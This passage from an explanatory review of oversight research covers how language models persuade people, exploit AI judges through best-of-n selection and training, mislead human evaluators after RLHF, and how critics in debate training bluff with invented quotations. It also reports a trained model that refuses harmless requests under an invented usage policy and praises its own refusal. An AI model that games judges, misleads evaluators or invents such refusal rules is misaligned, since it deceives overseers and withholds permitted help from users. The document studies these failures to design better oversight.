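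People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. These rates seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms, but the effect was strongest for missing steps. People's agreement with the model and their stated trust in it hardly changed, so they apparently checked the confident explanations less without finding them more trustworthy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also found that people relied too much on confidently worded answers in every language it tested.

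Missing steps were also the hardest errors to find. People caught 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. A contradiction appears in the text, but readers can notice a missing step only by working out what should have been there.

### When the model argues for the wrong answer

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured how much the same model can help and harm. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts, and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned this partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer on each question. The quiz takers knew only that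 their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

| Partner | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone scored 70.2%. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a wrong answer. In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss was 17.5.

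By these numbers, Claude's help would raise average accuracy if Claude argued for the right answer more than about 55% of the time. If it did so 80% of the time, people would score about 77%, better than they did alone but worse than if they had always deferred to Claude. They might also trust a model more if they knew it was usually right, which would increase both the gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong.

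Over the ten questions, people became less likely to follow the models' wrong arguments, by 1.6 points per question for Claude, while their response to right arguments didn't change significantly. Claude's advantage over human persuaders seemed to be linked to extreme words such as "completely" and "totally," but this analysis only counted words, so it can't establish that those words caused the advantage.

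This experiment compares advice with no advice, so the effect includes learning which answer the partner favored. Other experiments have shown everyone the model's answer and given only some people an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly.

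Accuracy can easily stay flat in this situation. If a model is right on a share *a* of two-choice questions and an explanation makes people follow it *r* points more often whether or not it is right, their accuracy changes by:

*ra* − *r*(1 − *a*) = *r*(2*a* − 1)

If a model is right 70% of the time, people who follow it 5 percentage points more often become only 2 points more accurate. When the model is wrong, they are also 5 points more likely to accept its answer.

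Explanations don't always do detectable harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. Overconfidence is a more consistent problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, but they became more confident. Recchia and colleagues found a similar rise in confidence after people researched an answer themselves.

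### Remedies and what they achieved

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On 400 pairs of ordinary chatbot replies, this raised the judges' agreement with human preferences by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On about 200 pairs in which the worse answer had some superficial appeal, it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points, because one answer was always better and every tie counted as an error. A developer could send the ties to another judge instead. With decision models, Lukassen and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders. This removes the order bias completely but requires two runs per comparison instead of one. It changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

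Requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% on the pairs with superficially appealing wrong answers, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 83.5%. It also reduced both models' preference for formatted answers, though that preference remained substantial. Kenton and colleagues had found no such benefit for judges of debates, so developers should test it on their own judge and task.

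None of Soumik's remedies reduced length bias in all the judges. A word limit stops one side from writing far more than the other, but it doesn't affect tone or jargon. In the quiz experiment, Claude's messages averaged 70 words and people's averaged 14, but length no longer significantly predicted persuasion once the analysis included wording and emotional tone. Shorter messages might therefore have been nearly as persuasive.

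Asking the judge to look for particular errors has had clearer results. When Park and colleagues asked a model whether an explanation contained any error, it caught 31% of the missing steps. When they gave it a list of error types to look for, it caught 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of the flawless explanations in both cases. Asking specifically about missing steps raised the detection rate to 90%, but also raised false alarms to 50%. If 20 of 100 explanations lack a step and the rest are flawless, the model would catch about two more missing steps with the narrower question than with the list, but would raise 24 more false alarms.

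Focusing on concrete evidence looks promising for human judges but is unproven. In the detective experiment, people who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their choice. But nearly all the people who cited physical evidence had read one of the two easiest stories. They were right more often than the others on one of those stories (85% against 25%) and less often on the other (63% against 76%). They also sided with the altered speeches 69% of the time, so attending to evidence didn't protect them from the style. Nobody had assigned them to look for physical evidence, and Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues only suggest testing checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges.

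A developer can also hide the model's answer from the judge. Xu and colleagues found that people who saw the model's two top choices relied on it too much, while people who answered parts of the question without seeing its answer did not. This probably works only if the judge sees none of the model's answers. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who had some of the parts filled in by Gemini still corrected fewer of its errors than people without help.

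## Training a model to win the judge's approval

Researchers in the style experiments chose in advance how to alter an argument. A model trained to win the judge's approval will learn what sways the judge by trial and error, even if nobody knows what that is. A judge can therefore rule well on a model's ordinary answers and still fail badly on answers selected to win its approval.

### Keeping the answer the judge likes best

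The effect is easiest to see with best-of-*n*, where the developer keeps the judge's favorite of *n* answers. Suppose a model's answers to a question come in three kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 0.9 |
| Plainly wrong | 30% | 0.3 |
| Wrong but convincing | 10% | 0.95 |

A faulty booking program that handles every list of requests the office manager thinks of trying would belong to the last kind.

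The kept answer is right if none of the *n* answers is a convincing wrong one and at least one is right. The chance of drawing no convincing wrong answer is 0.9ⁿ. That includes the case where all *n* answers are plainly wrong, which has a chance of 0.3ⁿ, so we subtract it:

accuracy = 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ

For other proportions, the formula is (1 − *c*)ⁿ − *w*ⁿ, where *c* is the share of convincing wrong answers and *w* the share of plainly wrong ones.

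| *n* | Accuracy of the kept answer | Judge's average score for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 72% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 65% | 0.91 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.93 |

A second answer helps because it cuts the chance of ending up with a plainly wrong answer from 30% to 9%, while raising the chance of a convincing wrong one only from 10% to 19%. With more answers, few plain errors remain to be removed, but the chance of ending up with a convincing wrong answer keeps rising. The judge's score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score sees steady improvement.

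If this judge accepts every answer it scores above 0.5, it rules correctly on 90% of the model's ordinary answers. At *n* = 10, it accepts almost every kept answer and rules correctly on 35% of them.

Another judge with the same 90% accuracy could be safe to use if it scored the convincing wrong answers 0.85 instead of 0.95. It would still accept them, but a right answer would always score higher, so the accuracy of the kept answer would be 1 − 0.4ⁿ, or more than 99.9% at *n* = 10. Accuracy on ordinary answers can't distinguish these two judges because they differ in how they rank the most convincing wrong answers against the right ones.

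Making convincing errors rarer only means that the problem appears at a larger *n*. If they make up 1% of answers instead of 10%, accuracy is about 90% at *n* = 10 but falls to 37% at *n* = 100. A developer who checks the judge on 100 ordinary answers would expect to see only one such error.

Training can apply far more pressure than this. Suppose the developer keeps whichever of two answers the judge prefers, then trains the model to produce the three kinds of answer in the resulting proportions: 72% right, 9% plainly wrong and 19% convincing but wrong. Repeating the selection with the new model gives 65% accuracy, the same as best-of-4 from the original. Each further round doubles *n*, so ten rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which leaves almost no right answers. Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but it compounds in a similar way.

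### Accurate judges that training exploited

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on math problems, using seven judge models that compared its answers with a reference answer. One judge was 98% accurate on the model's ordinary answers but accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems. A less accurate judge (93%) accepted it on only 13%. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

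Training can reinforce a trick only after the model has produced it. Lyu and colleagues therefore predicted which trick a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model produced each one by how often the judge accepted it. For example, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded in 1.2% of answers, while one that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded in 0.9%. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a trick, the one it exploited first had the highest product. In only six of those runs was it also the trick that the judge accepted most often.

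The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem, and on a hard problem, an answer using a trick the judge accepts is often the only one that gets any reward. This is a concern for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard problems. However, Lyu and colleagues had planted the tricks in the model beforehand because it almost never produced them by itself. Without this step, it did not exploit the judge within 300 training steps.

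A better judge may also just change what the hacking looks like. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges of several sizes to imitate a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the smaller judges' scores. The judges that gave a score immediately agreed closely with the stronger judge on ordinary answers, but every model trained on their scores ended up hacking its judge, though this took longer with larger judges. The model's scores from its own judge rose while its scores from the stronger judge fell.

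A model trained with a judge that reasoned before scoring could still learn to hack it, even though the stronger judge's scores rose too. When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the trained models, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on creative writing. A second judge is therefore a poor test for hacking if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

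### Training on human approval

An early test with people came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models, one to answer two-choice questions about the QuALITY stories and argue for its answer, and the other to solve programming problems. Instead of having people score every output, they used stand-ins for human approval:

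- For the stories, a reward model scored the answers. In one version it had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and in the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena.
- For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

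The researchers then had people judge 250 outputs from each model before training and 250 after, without telling them which were which. For the reading questions, 35 people had three minutes per question and could look at the story. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong verdicts | False acceptances |
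|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were correct barely changed after training. People approved more of them because the wrong ones had become harder to recognize. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra approvals didn't come from less effort.

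Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other partway through an argument. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Training also made the programs harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its layout was clear enough for the evaluator to find the mistake.

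When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and false acceptances rose much less. The imperfect reward, rather than the training method, therefore seemed responsible for the larger rise.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the software cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average story has about 5,000. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. Training under these conditions could hardly teach the model to answer correctly, although it could still make its answers more convincing.

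They reran the version with general preferences, giving both models the full story, using a newer base model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost improvement, but the decline they saw when reproducing the original setup also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

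Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because real supervisors can't check everything either. But Wen and colleagues' original paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

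The people in the original study did approve more wrong answers, so the experiment is still good evidence of what can happen when a reward can't depend on the truth, but it is weak evidence of how often normal training misleads people. The criticism affects the programming result less, because the reward there came from running the code. However, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to read.

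Some separate evidence suggests that a model can gain approval while becoming less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common on its main benchmark.

### Training for solutions that a small judge can check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers, rather than for the judge's approval, may make its solutions impossible for a weaker judge to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school math. When they rewarded only the final answer, accuracy rose, but the model began solving each problem several times over and its writing became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate.

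The researchers then tried to keep solutions checkable by training the proposer and a much smaller judge in alternating rounds:

1. They trained the judge to score right solutions above wrong ones, using an answer key.
2. They trained the proposer under two different instructions. As a "helpful" proposer, it earned rewards for right solutions that convinced the judge. As a "sneaky" one, it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the judge.
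3. They added solutions from both roles to the judge's training data and began the next round from the original models.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how far a solution's score exceeded the average for that problem and role. A helpful solution scoring 0.4 above average got 0.4 if it was right and −0.4 if it was wrong. The signs were reversed for a sneaky solution. Any solution with a below-average score got −1, whether or not it was right.

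Over the rounds, the helpful proposer solved more problems, and people checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and right much more often. But they were right less often than those of the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think it could be reduced by letting one model reason without restrictions and training a second to turn the result into a readable solution.

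The judge also became harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky proposers against it with three rewards, and the proposers needed more and more training to find a weakness. After the first round, none could exploit a judge one-hundredth the size of the proposer within 8,000 training steps. A judge one-thousandth the size stayed vulnerable to proposers trained with two of the three rewards until the fifth round.

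When the judge was as large as the proposer, it stopped becoming more robust and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because a proposer can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge like itself. Training became unstable with a judge one ten-thousandth the proposer's size. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases.

They also rewarded the proposer for the judge's score alone, with no roles and no answer key. In each round, they continued training until fewer than 20% of solutions were right, then trained the judge on the results. Accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, but people didn't get better at checking the solutions. In the training with roles, people caught fewer of the sneaky proposer's errors in later rounds. Both findings about people came from a pilot study with design flaws.

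For someone like the office manager, the most useful result is that training a model to write solutions a small model can check also made them easier for people to check. But this result comes from one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. The method also needs an answer key to train the judge, even in the version where the proposer doesn't use one. For problems without a key, a developer would have to train the model on problems that have one and hope it still writes checkable solutions.

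### Selecting critiques as well as answers

A critic might protect the judge without an answer key. Training a proposer and critic together is expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tried to preview the result more cheaply by applying best-of-*n* to both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the proposer and critic, and the smaller open model Qwen3.6-35B was the main judge.

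For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The instructions forbade the critic to concede that a solution was right and the proposer to concede that it was wrong. The judge answered only "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and its score was the probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

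With this tree of answers, the researchers could calculate the effect of selection without generating anything new. If they rank *N* solutions from worst to best by the judge's score, best-of-*n* picks the solution with rank *r* with probability:

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no drawn solution ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below *r*. The reasoning is the same as in the example with three kinds of answers. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected at *n* = 1 and an 18% chance at *n* = 10.

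To include the critic, they worked from the inside out:

1. For each solution, they ranked the critiques by how far each lowered the judge's score, and used the formula to favor the most damaging ones.
2. They averaged the judge's scores with those probabilities to get one value for the solution.
3. They ranked the solutions by these values and used the formula again to favor the best.
4. They calculated the chance that the selected solution was right.

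A rebuttal adds one more layer, in which selection favors the replies that raise the judge's score most.

The main test had only 28 questions, all of which Sonnet usually got wrong. They came from programming contests, ARC-AGI logic puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. On the ten programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone led to judge hacking, where the judge approved more of the selected solutions while fewer of them were right. On the logic puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 points, so even a weak judge's score can help select correct solutions on some tasks.

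Adding a critic removed the hacking on the programming questions. The judge approved fewer solutions, and more of the selected ones were right. The critic also helped on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers let the proposer think for longer, by a similar amount of text. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

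Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference compared with using the critic unchanged, and the same was true of selecting rebuttals. The pattern held for other proposers and judges, and generally for a second set of 30 questions picked more randomly.

### What the null result hides

The effect varied by question. Choosing stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, typically because these critiques identified an input on which the program failed. It hurt on another question because even the strongest critique couldn't identify such an input, and the selection rewarded persuasive but mistaken objections.

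One of the cases where it helped is less reassuring on closer inspection. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the center. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched the one example it was given. The formula fails for a star with two arms of one point each, where it gives 6 and the correct answer is 5. The first step always reaches one of the outer points. Each trip back to the center and out again takes two steps and has a one-half chance of reaching the other point, so the walk needs two such trips on average, which adds four steps to the first.

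A weak critique gave the wrong result for this case, 6, and called the formula right here by accident. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4, which is also wrong, and called the formula refuted. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The input does break the formula, so the conclusion was right, but the judge evidently missed the calculation error. A critic rewarded for this kind of success might learn to claim counterexamples whether or not they exist.

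The null result also doesn't show that improving a critic is useless. As selection gets stronger, the calculation depends on fewer of the 50 critiques and becomes noisier, so a small benefit would be hard to detect. The plain critic may have left little room for improvement on these questions. Gould and colleagues suggest that a better critic might matter only once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one.

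According to a follow-up comment on their post, extra critiques can help by averaging out the judge's noise or by supplying a more damaging attack. Averaging had a large effect. Picking the most damaging critique had little effect, except on programs when there was also a rebuttal. In the main comparison, each solution's value with the plain critic is already an average over all 50 critiques. Some of the benefit of adding a critic therefore probably comes from asking the judge 50 times, and a developer who can get only one critique per answer may benefit less.

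### Why full training may turn out differently

Best-of-*n* can choose only among answers the model already gives. In the math experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the tricks appeared in 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers, so a pool of 50 would contain one about 0.5% of the time. A long training run has many more chances to produce a trick and can then make it common. Training can also carry a trick from one question to the next, which best-of-*n* can't do because it starts afresh each time. For example, a proposer might learn a phrase that wins over the judge on any topic.

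The setup differed from real training in other ways. The judge gave its verdict in one word. Letting it reason first on the programming questions raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. Sonnet had no hidden space to think, so as a critic it often raised and withdrew several objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge might discount it. The researchers didn't test how much the results depended on their instructions to the models.

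Gould and colleagues think a method must succeed with best-of-*n* to work in training, but that this success doesn't guarantee it will. They argue that the pressure was at least strong enough to be informative, because it changed the proposer's chance of winning by more than 20 points and produced hacking at *n* = 10. They also cite earlier research in which accuracy changed with the judge's score in a similar way under best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning went further along the same curve. That research involved one model and a fixed scorer, so the result may not hold when a critic is learning too. Without a critic, accuracy does decline in full training as well. In 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer trained only on the judge's verdicts earned rising rewards while its accuracy fell.

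## Training a critic together with the proposer

Kenton and colleagues tried to stop this decline by training a critic along with the proposer. A trick that fools a judge reading alone may fail once a critic points it out, and if the proposer finds a new trick, the critic can learn to point that out too. But the same training also rewards the critic for tricks that fool the judge.

### The rules and the critic's incentive

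On each problem, the game goes like this:

1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, also reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer earns *r*, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic earns 1 − *r*.

The judge stays fixed throughout training. A single model acts as both proposer and critic under different instructions, so training in one role can affect its performance in the other. In about half of the training examples, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the algorithm reinforces those with the highest rewards. In the other half, it writes several critiques of the same solution.

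The critic's reward is the share of the eight votes it wins, whether or not it is right. If the manager's booking program is correct and the critic says so, the proposer will probably get all eight votes and the critic's reward will be 0. If the critic instead raises a false objection that wins two votes, its reward is 0.25. If the program is faulty, a real counterexample might win seven votes, for a reward of 0.875. The critic may therefore get more reward for true objections than for false ones, but it still gets more for a false objection than for honest agreement.

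In the experiment, this reward mattered more than the instructions. The critic's standard instructions were to act as an honest broker, confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training but rarely later, and it ended up behaving just like a critic instructed to argue against every solution.

In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie as long as the solutions get better, because a developer would keep only the proposer's solution after training and discard the critique. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, though its job is closer to a prosecutor's. The method relies on real flaws persuading the judge more often than invented ones, which makes a correct solution the proposer's best strategy.

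### An earlier attempt with assigned sides

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate, after a 2023 attempt found no significant improvement. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Llama model to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read, and assigned each debater an answer. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they first trained on human verdicts because the original version agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

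At each point in a debate, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each one and recorded the judge's average final confidence in that side, *c*₁ or *c*₂. They converted the difference into a probability that the first speech was better:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*c*₁ − *c*₂)))

If the two speeches led to confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, the target preference for the first speech was 80%. Training pushed the model toward roughly that preference, so a large difference in confidence counted for more than a small one.

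After this training, judges of the model's debates were 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant in the same way didn't make its judge more accurate. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less. A second judge, GPT-4o, mostly agreed with the first about which versions of the debater were the most persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), apparently because the consultants had learned what worked on one particular judge.

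Rebuttals contributed little, though. Averaged over the whole training run, judges were right 68% of the time with a single consultant and 77% with a debate. They scored 75% when they read two consultants' cases side by side, even though neither consultant had seen the other's arguments. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from having both cases to compare. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether training helps the judge. They didn't test whether it improves the proposer, because they assigned the sides and the model couldn't learn to choose better answers.

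### Results on math problems

In the 2026 experiment, the proposer chose its own answers. Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the AIME, an American high-school math competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

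Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy on new problems rose, peaked and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The judge's MCC, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. For comparison, the researchers trained the proposer with an answer key instead of a judge.

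| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The answer key shows roughly how much the model could have learned with perfect verdicts. Using the unrounded figures, the share of that gap which the critic closed is:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

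This percentage is quite uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another. If the true peak with the answer key were 75.9%, the lower end of its interval, the critic would have closed about 66% of the gap. If the true peak with the critic were 73.7%, it would have closed only 23%. The answer-key figure also comes from a single training run, while the figure without a critic comes from three runs and the figure with a critic comes from four. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they were calculated as if several answers to the same problem were independent.

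Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain, which seems right. Training without a critic might have produced a good model at some point, but a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop.

The critic made training slower. Only half of the examples improved the proposer's solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate (how much each step changes the model) to a quarter to keep training stable.

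### What each side learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments that read as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

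Most of this disappeared when the proposer faced a critic, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally blamed the problem. The critic learned two main approaches. It pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

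Persuasion may be easier to learn than math because the same trick can work on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained with the answer key did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practiced. The models trained on a judge's verdicts showed a smaller drop in reward. The researchers conclude that skill at persuading a judge transfers to new problems more easily than skill at solving them, so even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behavior widely.

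Two other remedies, which needed no critic, did worse than ordinary training. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. The length apparently swayed the judge, and the proposer's accuracy fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding them. These limits kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate.

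In their post, Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking is "probably the default result" of training with debate unless developers restrict the players. One reason they give is the order of play. The critic can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject supposedly catastrophic errors.

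A critic with too little room to explain a subtle error may also do better by raising a simpler but weaker objection. The right limit presumably depends on the judge and the task, and a developer would have trouble finding it without an answer key. The researchers had one in these experiments, so they could see when accuracy collapsed.

### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues simulated a larger gap in ability by stopping the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The proposer learned to exploit this weaker judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply nearly made up for the judge's weakness, although a reply had brought no benefit with the standard judge.

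When facing the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's replies used capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge seemed to pay more attention to the math after reading both sides, and its verdicts stayed accurate for longer. Exaggerated arguments can apparently still help a judge if the two sides' exaggerations partly cancel out, but this is a fragile way to get accurate verdicts.

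The researchers also told the proposer to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a peak similar to the earlier one, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. This held even with the weakened judge and a critic also told to mislead, though the judge's verdicts were worse.

Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a learned goal may be harder to remove than an instruction. The game also works only if both sides try to win, and models that were already misaligned could instead cooperate to fool the judge. The hope is to begin training before models would do this, and from then on to ensure that they gain nothing by cooperating.

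### When answers improve but verdicts get worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), who got a more worrying result from a similar game. Wells and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B on competition math, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version, the judge read a solution and a critique. In a longer version, the proposer also replied to the critique, and the critic then gave a final response.

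The proposer's accuracy rose in both versions, ending higher than after training without a critic but lower than after training with an answer key. In the longer version, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more right answers. The judge hadn't changed, but the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language that swayed the judge. Sometimes the critic agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. When the judge was as capable as the debaters, the same problem developed more slowly and was less severe.

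Wells and colleagues blame this behavior on the rules, under which the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, has no incentive to be honest, and speaks last. They expect similar behavior with other models and tasks. They suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

Kenton and colleagues instead emphasize the models and the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used, and could judge solutions to them well, so it had little left to learn. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by restricting how much it could write before answering. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model had to improve at both solving problems and finding mistakes. They also used more capable models and updated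 all of the model's parameters.

Both explanations could be partly right, but the runs without a word limit favor the first. Even with harder problems and stronger models, the critic took over the game until the researchers restricted it. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens (more than 500 words) for each piece of writing, several times Kenton and colleagues' limits. Neither team varied these differences one at a time, and Wells and colleagues report only one run of each version, so the two experiments can't settle the question.

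### Are better answers enough?

It may seem odd that a proposer can improve while the judge gets worse. The training algorithm that Wells and colleagues used compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. It therefore matters how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones, not how many it accepts overall. In this made-up example, 80% of the proposer's answers are right:

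| Critic | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 50% | 82% | 40 points |
| Harsh | 40% | 5% | 51% | 35 points |
| Irresistible | 5% | 5% | 23% | 0 points |

Replacing the mild critic with the harsh one makes the judge much less accurate but hardly reduces the proposer's incentive to be right. With the irresistible critic, right answers no longer get more reward than wrong ones, so the proposer learns nothing.

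If a developer keeps only the proposer's solutions, only the quality of those solutions matters, and the harsh critic may be acceptable. But the developer would need an answer key to tell the harsh critic from the irresistible one, because the judge rejects most answers in both cases. A falling acceptance rate could also mean the proposer is getting worse. Without the right answers, Wells and colleagues would not have known that accuracy was still rising.

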